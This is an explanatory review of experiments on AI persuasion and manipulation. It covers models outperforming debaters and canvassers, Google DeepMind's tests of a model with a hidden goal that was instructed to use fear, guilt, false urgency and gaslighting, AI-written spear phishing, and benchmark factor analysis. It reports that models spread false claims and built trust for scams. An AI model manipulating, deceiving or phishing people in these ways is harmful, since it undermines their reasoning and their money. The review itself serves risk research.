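In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy before and after a conversation. They answered three questions on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Software randomly assigned each participant to an AI model or a human who tried to persuade them of the position, or to a control conversation in which an AI chatted about a neutral subject. The researchers needed the control because people's answers can change between two surveys even if nobody argues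 with them. If people who start at 40 finish at 54 after an argument and at 41 after a neutral chat, the estimated effect of the argument is 13 points.

The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine. The two sides took turns typing, for a median of six turns and 14 minutes. To keep human persuaders from using AI, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders couldn't begin typing until their partner had replied.

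The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In these three experiments, they were instructed to persuade by supplying information.

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Ordinary Prolific users | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | Came through a four-round online persuasion contest | 5.6 |
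| Elite debaters | Competed at world championships; held about five practice conversations each | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | Also practised against the AI and reviewed their own results | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | Worked for a UK fundraising firm; median of about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |

The experts had good reasons to try hard. Some could win £1,000 bonuses, and the canvassers earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week in advance. The canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points compared with a neutral chat, but the AI in the same experiment moved them by nearly twice as much.

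The debaters trailed the AI by 4.6 points in an analysis that pools the experiments. Compared only with the AI conversations in their own experiment, they trailed by 6.0 points, about as much as the canvassers did. Debaters coached with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at key moments trailed by 4.1 points in their own experiment, so coaching may have helped a little.

An exceptional individual might still beat the models, but Hackenburg and colleagues found nobody who did. They estimated that persuaders within a group typically differed by only about 0.7 points, so a debater who closed the 4.6-point gap with the models would be very rare. This estimate is shaky for the elite debaters, who held about 18 conversations each. The debaters' results showed no measurable spread, so the researchers used the figure for all the groups combined. They also didn't test experienced politicians,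 negotiators or salespeople.

The human persuaders also don't seem to have lost because they chose the wrong style. They said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the AI's lead over them was 6.0 points.

### Raising money for charity

In the fourth experiment, the researchers measured donations because people can report a new opinion without giving anything up. Each participant received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could give any part of it to Save the Children. The researchers instructed the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to offer concrete facts about what a donation achieves. The AI competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

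Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6. The difference was 14.7 points, or about 15 pence a person. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and its donors also gave more.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is much less certain than the 15 pence, because the control group had only 341 people and the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be between 1.5 and 11.6 points. The stakes were also far lower than in ordinary fundraising. AppcoUK had collected £824,297 from 22,583 donors, an average of about £36.50 each, whereas these participants were dividing a pound they had just been given.

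### Why the models were more persuasive

An elite debater took 95 seconds on average to send a 54-word message, while a model took less than a second to send 294 words. Over six turns, that comes to about 320 words from the debater and 1,760 from the model.

The researchers think the extra words change more minds because they carry more factual claims. They counted checkable statements, such as what a policy would cost or how many people it would affect, and found that the models made about 37 per conversation.

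To test the explanation, they slowed some models down to a debater's pace and shortened their messages to a debater's length. Models are bad at writing to an exact length, so the researchers set a new target each day:

target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the conversations already collected. If debaters average 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations, its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. Overly long early messages therefore led to shorter ones later.

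The restricted models averaged 55 words and 92 seconds per message, and made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted models. They were 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted models and about as persuasive as the coached debaters. Participants' ratings of the arguments' strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well their partner understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much.

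The number of claims also predicted results across the experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, and found that the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once they accounted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference in persuasive effect between AI and people.

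The 89% figure describes group averages, so it doesn't mean that counting claims would predict whether a particular person changes their mind. The restriction also changed several things at once. For example, a participant who waits a minute and a half for each reply may get bored. Length alone is a less likely explanation, because the number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of words when the researchers analysed both together.

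They call their explanation "claim density", but the total number of claims seems to matter more than how tightly they are packed. Over six turns, a restricted model made about one claim every 28 words, compared with one every 48 for an unrestricted model, but it was still less persuasive. It is unclear why the total matters. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a person finds convincing, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

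### Training and instructions

The same explanation had emerged a year earlier from a larger set of experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK to find out which features of a model make it persuasive.

Model size mattered less than many people had feared. Using ten times as much computing power in pretraining added about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size, but had different later training, differed by 3.5 points. Giving a model personal information about the participant added only about 0.4 points.

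Instructions made a bigger difference. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to frame the argument around the listener's moral values were less persuasive than those given the basic instruction.

The researchers also partly made up for the lack of an automatic check on whether a message has worked by training a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. They trained it on 56,283 conversations with before-and-after ratings. At each turn, the first model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the second chose one. This raised the effect of a small downloadable model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, which was at least as good as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. A group with little money could therefore build a fairly persuasive system,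 provided it could obtain enough rated conversations. Partly for this reason, the 2026 team has published only 24 example transcripts. Outsiders can check its statistics but can't count the claims in most of the conversations for themselves.

In the 2025 experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If that rate held at any number of claims, going from 12 to 37 would add 7.5 points, but the difference in the 2026 experiment was 4.2. Each additional claim probably adds less as the number of claims grows.

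Other researchers' results support part of this account. Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven models on two American political issues with 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). On charging illegal immigrants the same lower college fees as state residents, the models raised support by 20.3 percentage points and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. But telling the models to use facts, in the exact words of the 2025 experiments, made no overall difference to their persuasiveness, and it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

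*Just the Facts* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI argued against people's conspiracy beliefs. The AI was much less persuasive when told to avoid evidence and reasoned counterargument. When told to be brief, it used about half as many words and made 17.7 claims instead of 26.2, with no detectable loss of persuasiveness. If each doubling of claims adds about 2.6 points, as the restricted models' results imply, making fewer claims should have reduced the effect by about 1.5 points. A reduction that large is barely within the experiment's margin of error. Facts seem to matter in both settings, but someone who believes a particular conspiracy may need a few good rebuttals more than a long list.

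### True and false claims

If people discounted false claims, the number of accurate claims should predict persuasion better than the total number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found the reverse. Accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasion between groups, and all claims accounted for 89%. This is weak evidence by itself, because there were only 13 groups and software did the fact-checking, so any mistakes it made would make the count of accurate claims less reliable.

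But participants seemed unable to tell when their partner was wrong. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up (0.05, where 0 is no correlation and 1 is a perfect one). The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

In the 2025 experiments, telling models to use facts made some of them less accurate. The share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. When the researchers told a Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. The false claims from models told to use facts therefore look like a by-product of making so many claims, and a model can mislead people in this way even if nobody has told it to.

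### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, a median of ten months after the first three experiments, the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still ahead by 1.5 points.

About 14% of the AI's effect remained, though the margin of error on the 1.9 points allows anything from about 3% to 26%. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up, so they had more freedom in how to analyse it, but they used the same statistical models as before. The AI still led when they accounted for people who hadn't come back.

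In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If the effect kept fading at that rate, about 1% would remain after five months and almost nothing after ten. The 2026 result therefore suggests that most of the fading happens early and a small part of the effect lasts, although the two follow-ups involved different models and issues.

That remainder is evidence that the original effect was real, because participants who had only wanted to please the researchers would have had little reason to give a slightly different answer many months later. But it is so small that one conversation in January would hardly affect a vote in November, though the same conversation a few weeks before the vote could matter much more.

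About four and a half months after the charity experiment, participants received another £1 and chose again. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on giving.

### Changing opinions and getting people to act

Campaigns usually try to get people to do something, and a model that is good at changing opinions may not be as good at this. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and protecting trees. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate page. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

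The researchers then checked whether the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second.

The two effects could still be related. With so few versions to compare, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The strategies also won fairly similar numbers of signatures, which makes any relation harder to detect.

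There is better evidence that the effects on opinions and on signatures have different causes. Versions of the AI that participants said taught them more also changed their opinions more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but didn't get more signatures. In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight ways to get signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan when and how they would act and 23.7 for an AI that could choose freely among all the strategies.

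Opinions changed most among people who hadn't supported the cause, while signing rose most among those who had. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilisation. This fits the idea that someone who already wants more protection for trees doesn't need a long list of facts about them, and may sign as soon as someone brings up the petition and explains how.

The number of claims the AI made may therefore not explain its success at raising money. Participants in the charity experiment rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven methods the researchers asked about, from stirring emotion to explaining what a donation achieves. People who had just decided to give may have rated everything about their partner highly, so we can't tell from the ratings which method worked.

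### Persuasion outside the experiments

The experiments used only text, which favours whoever types faster. The elite debaters produced about 34 words a minute, including thinking time. People speak several times faster than that, and a model speaking aloud would have to slow down for its listener to follow. If the number of claims explains the AI's lead, the lead should shrink in spoken conversation. A human campaigner working in text could also paste in prepared replies, which the experiments didn't allow.

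Hiding the AI's identity may not have helped it persuade people. In the conspiracy experiment, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken its effect.

Payment probably matters more, because the participants had agreed in advance to have a conversation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) describes a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. If everyone who replied had moved by 13 points, the average change among all targeted voters would have been about 0.2 points. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied kept texting for an hour or more, so a few voters were far more engaged than a typical participant in the experiments.

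Tadepalli concludes that AI's success in studies doesn't carry over to the real world. The low reply rate is good evidence that getting people's attention is the harder problem. His evidence from the election results is weaker. He points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and still did worse than the polls had predicted, but advertisements differ from conversations, and many other things affect an election.

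The persuaders and participants were also strangers. A friend or a family doctor starts with trust that neither a canvasser nor a chatbot has, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the AI may not be more persuasive than people like these.

Each result comes from a single conversation about an issue, and repeated conversations could strengthen or weaken the effect. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had persuaders steer people towards right or wrong answers in a ten-question quiz. People went along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and with human persuaders, who earned money for success, 59.9%. The model became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders didn't. It was steering people towards the wrong answer about half the time, which gave them a reason to stop trusting it.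 A voter who hears a false figure about immigration may never find out it was wrong, so trust might fade more slowly in politics.

Finally, the participants heard only one side. In an election or a courtroom, an opponent can challenge a false figure or point out what the other speaker has left out. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 written debates, each judged by five people, between Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. Judges rated it higher than the humans for clarity and confidence, but about equal for evidence and for how convincing it was. The model dates from 2024, so a current one might do better. But an opponent who knows the subject takes away part of the advantage that the AI had in the other experiments, because they can answer claims that most listeners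 would let pass.

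## Experiments on harmful manipulation by AI

A model that wins arguments may still be bad at manipulating people. Suppose a widower talks to a chatbot every evening for six months, and it gradually gets him to distrust his daughter and move his savings into a worthless fund. He doesn't know that somebody has given the chatbot an aim, so he has no argument to rebut. In a debate, the listener knows which position the speaker is defending, hears it for a few minutes and loses nothing by agreeing. The models that beat debaters and canvassers also seem to have relied mainly on facts, and supplying facts takes a different skill from exploiting somebody's loneliness.

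Researchers can't ethically run the widower's case as an experiment, since they would have to ruin people to learn how often such manipulation works. Instead, they use small stakes and short conversations, and tell participants the truth afterwards. Some studies are more cautious. For *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), researchers had a model write fraudulent emails aimed at particular individuals, but only asked other people to rate them, because testing them on their targets raised serious ethical concerns.

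### How Google DeepMind tested for manipulation

For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, researchers at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments on the company's model, Gemini 3 Pro. There were 10,101 participants, with 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. Each participant dealt with one subject: public policy (3,603 people), finance (3,309) or health (3,189).

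Participants first answered, on a scale from 0 to 100, questions such as whether police should use live facial recognition or how to split $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. About a third then read a set of cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with the AI, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to choose the risky fund. The researchers told the AI to use particular manipulative tactics in one version, and not to invent facts or deceive anyone in the other.

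Participants then gave their view again and had a chance to act on it. They could sign a petition, donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group, invest an extra $1 or give up some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious. Afterwards the researchers told participants this and quizzed them to make sure they had understood.

The researchers consider manipulation harmful even when it fails, because it interferes with a person's reasoning. They therefore measured how often the model used manipulative tactics ("propensity") separately from how often people changed their beliefs or acted ("efficacy"). They looked for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and making people doubt their own perception.

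In the public policy conversations, 30.3% of the AI's replies contained at least one of these tactics when it was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal and told not to deceive. Another language model counted the tactics. It was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of mostly difficult ones, so the gap between the two versions is more reliable than either percentage.

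### How well the tactics worked

These percentages are calculated from the study's counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who started on the opposite side from the AI or the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides: public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides: finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides: health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
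| Committed money: public policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Committed money: finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Committed money: health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The researchers report these effects as odds ratios, which can make them sound larger than they are. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. In finance, about 65% of people changed sides with the manipulating AI and about 35% with the cards. The odds were therefore about 1.9 (65/35) and 0.54 (35/65), for a ratio of about 3.4, though the share of people who changed sides was less than twice as large with the AI as with the cards.

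Telling the AI to manipulate people often had little effect on the outcome. On public policy, the AI used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when told to, but it changed only slightly more minds, and that small difference could be due to chance. Across the three subjects and four outcomes, the two versions of the AI had detectably different effects in only 3 of 12 comparisons.

Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to move towards the AI's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned another group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. However, the AI may have appealed to fear when somebody was already resisting, so these correlations don't establish which tactics work.

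Efficacy also includes every change of mind, whatever caused it. Both versions of the AI could offer good reasons as well as bad ones, and both hid their goal, so neither was an honest persuader. Researchers could measure how much manipulation adds by comparing them with a version that states its goal and uses only sound arguments.

### Differences between subjects and countries

The AI was most effective in finance, less so in public policy and least effective in health. The researchers concluded that its effectiveness in one domain was not highly predictive of its effectiveness in the others. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), the company's summary of the study, makes the stronger claim that success in one domain doesn't predict success in another.

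The ranking depends partly on how well the cards worked in each subject. When told to manipulate, the AI changed more people's minds about health than about public policy (55% compared with 49%). Its advantage over the cards was smaller in health because the cards there worked unusually well, perhaps because they appeared as reviews from other users. The AI may also have conversed less well about health, where participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable than in the other subjects. The researchers think its safety training on medical topics may be the cause.

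The study tested only one model, so it can't show whether a model that is better than others at manipulating people about money would also be better at manipulating them about health. That would require ranking several models in each subject. But the study does give developers a good reason not to assume that a model's results on politics also hold for financial advice.

Outcomes in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to act on their views about health and public policy, even though their beliefs had strengthened less. But these comparisons combine people who talked to the AI with people who read the cards. They show that Indian participants responded differently to the whole exercise, but they are weaker evidence that the AI itself affected them differently.

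### Phishing messages written by AI and by people

Fraud is a clearer case of manipulation, because the victim doesn't know what is happening and loses by cooperating. In phishing, a criminal sends a message that appears to come from somebody trustworthy, to get the recipient to open a link or hand over a password. Employers already send their staff harmless imitations as training, so researchers can observe whether people fall for the trick without stealing from them.

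The newest large trial took place during such training at a university with 7,741 employees. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) compared general messages with ones personalised to the recipient. Recipients clicked on 10.0% of the personalised messages written by AI and 24.2% of those written by a security researcher. For general messages, the rates were 3.7% for AI and 4.1% for people.

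The human researcher therefore did much better at personalised messages, though only 99 of those messages were delivered, so the true rate could be from about 17% to 34%. The AI's 10.0% seems to be a share of messages sent. The other figures are shares of messages delivered, and on that basis the AI's figure would be 10.4%.

Personalisation probably helped less than the overall figures suggest. Most of the general messages went to employees with no public information online, who may use email differently from the rest. Among employees with public information, about 6% clicked on a general message. Compared with that rate, personalisation by AI raised clicks by a factor of about 1.8, not the roughly 2.5 implied by the overall figures. More information didn't help the AI either, since people with the most material about them online clicked about half as often as the others.

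*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller trial, with 101 volunteers, in which messages by AI and messages by human experts had the same click rate, 54%. The rate was 56% when a person helped the AI and 12% for ordinary scam messages. With about 25 people in each group, a rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate between 35% and 72%, so the trial could have missed a fairly large difference. The AI may have done better than in the university trial because it was a leading commercial model of 2024, whereas Czybik and colleagues used small models that anyone can download.

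In an earlier trial with 112 people, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4's messages got 30–44% of recipients to click, and messages designed by people got 69–79%. AI seems to have improved since then, but the trials used different recipients and messages. Trends can also be misleading. According to Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt's research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025), the security company Hoxhunt's AI overtook its human experts between March 2023 and March 2025. It did so only because the humans' success rate fell sharply, from 4.2% to 2.25%, while the AI's fell slightly, from 2.9% to 2.78%.

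AI has a clearer advantage in cost. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of a personalised message at about $0.03, while the human researcher needed seven minutes for each one. A criminal could accept a lower click rate in return for reaching far more people. But none of these trials measured how many of the people who clicked would have gone on to lose money.

### Whether experiments understate or overstate the risk

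King describes DeepMind's materials as a way to measure manipulation "in the real world", but according to a note on the same page, behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Laboratory results could overstate or understate real-world manipulation.

As in the experiments with debaters and canvassers, participants in the DeepMind study had agreed in advance to take part and had little at stake. They had to keep talking for at least five exchanges and couldn't leave the browser window to check what the AI told them. In finance, where the AI did best, they also knew only what the researchers and the AI told them about the funds, which were invented. A person choosing a real pension can ask a friend or close the chat.

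Phishing trials also suggest that artificial settings inflate estimates of how often people click. Heiding and colleagues' volunteers had signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails", so they had a reason to open them, and about half clicked. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), people who rated simulated messages written by AI said they would open the link 36.9% of the time. At the university the rate was about 10%, and in Hoxhunt's data it was under 3%. The messages differed too, so the setting isn't the only possible cause, but what people say in a survey is a poor estimate of how often they click at work.

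Even the university trial is biased in both directions. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a statement from one of the institutes behind the trial, argues that the true effect is probably larger, because the models were simple and the staff had received training and a warning. But the university made sure that its spam filter let every message through, which a criminal can't do. Filters may also become harder to pass, since Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified phishing with 97.25% accuracy in a test of 381 emails.

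Experiments may understate the risk, mainly because they leave out the people and situations in which manipulation could do the most harm. The DeepMind researchers did not test companionship, romance or mental health, or manipulation tailored to vulnerable people. They also gave the AI milder instructions when it talked to real people, because harsher ones would not have been acceptable. When they gave it harsher instructions in conversations with simulated participants, 64.5% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic.

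An average can also hide rare but serious harm. Suppose the manipulating AI would badly harm one user in 500. About 3,400 people in the study used that version, so it would have harmed about seven of them, too few to show up in the results even if the researchers had allowed real harm. At the same rate, a popular chatbot with ten million users would badly harm 20,000 of them.

The effects of repeated contact are the hardest to judge. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment on romance scams in which participants messaged a human partner and an AI partner for seven days. Both partners followed the same instructions for building trust. At the end, 46% of participants complied with a request from the AI and 18% with one from the human. Participants also trusted the AI more, although some had briefly doubted that it was human because it seemed to know so much.

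This is the closest evidence to the widower's case, and it suggests that a model can build trust as well as win arguments. It doesn't show that the trust would survive months of contact or a request for a large sum. Longer contact also gives a person more chances to catch the model in a lie or to tell family about the new friend.

Most of AI's effect on political opinions fades within months, but a fraud victim who regrets a bank transfer the next morning may already have lost the money. DeepMind's experimental design also makes it hard to study whether an effect fades, because once researchers have told participants that a fund never existed, they can't return six months later to see whether people still believe in it.

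King says that DeepMind is exploring ethical ways to test discussions of deeply held personal beliefs, and plans to study audio, video and AI agents. With the victims' consent, researchers could also study conversations that have already done harm. They could learn from those records how a model gained someone's trust over months, but not how many other people ignored the same treatment.

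## Whether success at one task predicts success at another

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. But results can differ even between similar tasks, as when Google DeepMind's model had a bigger effect on people's decisions about money than on their decisions about health. Hacking, shopkeeping, military planning and persuasion have much less in common than those two subjects, so results may differ more among them.

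Nobody seems to have ranked the same models on all four tasks. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary benchmarks, so its value depends on how closely those benchmarks resemble attacking a network or running a shop.

### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general ability was the reason. Researchers now use factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could account for the correlations between many tests. The version with one factor is:

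score = loading × general factor + remainder

Researchers standardise the scores and the factor, so that the average model is at 0 and a typical model is about 1 above or below it. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. The part of a score that the factor doesn't explain reflects skills specific to that test, luck and marking errors.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance in the scores. The benchmarks' loadings, which are their correlations with that factor, ranged from 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, to 0.943 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

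The 75% is the average of the ten squared loadings, so it measures how well the factor accounts for the tests. One test predicts another less well than the factor does. In a one-factor model, two tests are related only through the factor, so their correlation is the product of their loadings. Two tests with loadings of 0.76 correlate at 0.76 × 0.76, or about 0.58. Each therefore explains about a third (0.58²) of the variance in the other.

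| Loadings of the two tests | Correlation | Variance that one explains in the other | Chance that the better model on one is better on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 and 0.76 | 0.58 | 33% | 70% |
| 0.834 and 0.818 (the two agent benchmarks) | 0.68 | 47% | 74% |
| 0.943 and 0.926 (the two highest) | 0.87 | 76% | 84% |

The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Even the weakest of these correlations is useful for predicting which model will do better, since a coin toss would be right only 50% of the time, but the prediction will still often be wrong.

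Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between scores on different benchmarks. The correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as between those from the same category (0.79).

Short questions can predict how well models work as agents. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) started with about 60,000 questions from 19 ordinary benchmarks and picked small sets, some of only 100, that tracked models' scores on four agent benchmarks. They tested the method on 14 models by predicting each one's score from the results of the others. The predictions were off by less than four percentage points on average and ranked pairs of models correctly about 85% of the time.

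Success at one of the four tasks may also partly predict success at the others, because all four draw on the same six competences, though in different proportions. A model that gets better at correcting its own mistakes, for example, should do better at all four.

### Models from different years

Scores also rise together because newer models are better at most things. Suppose models average 30 points on both a hacking test and a persuasion test in 2024, 50 on both in 2025 and 70 on both in 2026. Within each year, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10 points, and hacking and persuasion scores are uncorrelated. Across all three years, the scores still correlate at about 0.73, because differences between years account for about 267 of the total variance of 367 on each test. This correlation would not help a customer choosing among the 2026 models to predict one score from the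 other.

Release dates don't fully explain the correlations between benchmark scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that they explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in individual benchmarks. When he removed this trend from five benchmarks, the share of variance explained by the main component fell from 90% to 77%. Only 19 models had complete scores, but Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found much the same with 96 versions of recent models. After a similar adjustment, the main factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

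This adjustment may remove too much. Later models have better training and more data, as Zhu points out, so part of the trend is real progress. Still, anyone comparing models from the same month should expect success at one task to predict success at another less well than the usual correlations suggest.

The choice of models also affects what a factor seems to mean. *BenchScope* (2026) analysed agents that fix software bugs and found that the largest component was overall success. The next largest separated pre-2025 agents from later ones, which navigated a project's files differently. Someone who analysed only the older agents could have missed this difference.

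### What the factor might be

Krakauer distinguishes the fact that scores rise and fall together from the claim that a single capacity makes them do so. The general factor could summarise the scores without causing them, as a student's average mark summarises their exam results. Some of the correlation could also come from overlapping training text or from developers' efforts to do well on well-known benchmarks.

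The factor may instead mostly reflect the language model's size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, built a statistical model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores. The dominant factor from an ordinary factor analysis then disappeared. But size seems to be a poor guide to persuasion, since differences in later training mattered more in the large persuasion study of 2025.

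Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark results. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Learning to hack would make a model better at running a shop in the deep world, while in the contingent world its developer would also have to train it for business.

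Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world. It used a method related to factor analysis, and the main component captured about half of the variance. Models scored high on a smaller component if they were good at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, but weak at vision and perhaps at mathematics. Anthropic made the five models that scored highest on it, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and this had not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. But the component was only borderline statistically significant, and those five models date from 2024 and 2025.

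### Failures to predict how agents perform

Some comparisons have found little relation between scores on ordinary tests and scores on agent tasks. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared six models that had scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, before any training as assistants. After that training, their scores on SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix faults in real software, differed by as much as 30 points.

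This conflicts less with Song and colleagues' result than it seems to. A test can't predict much if every model gets nearly the same score, just as height predicts little among basketball players who are all about two metres tall. Song and colleagues also chose their questions because the answers tracked agent scores, whereas Qin and colleagues used whole benchmarks. Answers to ordinary questions can therefore help predict how agents perform even when a benchmark's total score doesn't. But three of Song and colleagues' four agent benchmarks were about software, so their result is weak evidence about tasks involving shops or armies.

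A model that does well on a static test can also do poorly on a task that changes as it works. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) compared ten models' scores on questions about long documents with their performance as agents, and found generally weak correlations, with the weakest for coding and using tools. A model that can find a fact in a long report may still lose track of what it promised a customer when it runs a shop, where the record grows with every order.

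Planning also consists of separate skills. In *From Atomic to Agentic*, Kuang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on planning solutions to mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 wrote the best complete plans but ranked fourth at choosing the next step in a partly finished solution. The gap might be wider in running a shop or commanding troops, where, unlike in mathematics, a supplier or an enemy can do something unexpected and force a change of plan.

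Benchmarks don't reliably predict what users think of an agent either. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) examined whether differences between two models on seven software benchmarks matched differences in users' ratings. The correlation was 0.66 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, and −0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. With only seven benchmarks, either figure could be due to chance.

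### Good rankings and good performance

Correlations describe how models compare with one another, so they don't show whether any model is good enough. If we subtracted 50 points from every model's score on one test, that test's correlations with all other tests would stay the same.

A model can outrank most others in a business simulation and still do poorly. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), 12 models each ran a simulated start-up for a year, starting with $200,000. Only three consistently finished with more than that, so the fourth-ranked model could still have lost money in some runs. In *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), models buy goods from suppliers and sell them abroad. Even the best model did much worse than strategies designed by people.

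*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that two steps separate a test score from useful results. The score has to reflect an ability, and the ability has to lead to those results. Even if both connections are loose, scores can still rank models correctly, but they may not show how much better one model is than another. A model that scores twice as high as another on a business test won't necessarily earn twice as much money, and it may earn none.

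None of the ten benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues analysed involves running a firm, commanding forces or changing anyone's mind. Eight cover areas such as science, mathematics, programming and reading long documents. The other two test models as agents, one by having them type commands into a computer and the other by having them handle customer service. The loadings of these ten tests don't determine the loading of a new one. If a test of persuasion had a loading of 0.4, GPQA Diamond scores would explain only about 14% of the variance in its scores.

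Zhu's set of 12 benchmarks comes somewhat closer, because four of them imitate paid work. These four didn't form a factor of their own, so they seem to measure much the same thing as the academic tests. Three factors together predicted scores on them slightly better than one did, by about 4% of the variance, but this reversed when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods. The result gives little support to the idea of a separate talent for work, but the tests cover single jobs and don't require a model to keep a business going for a year.

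### The Claude 4.6 generation

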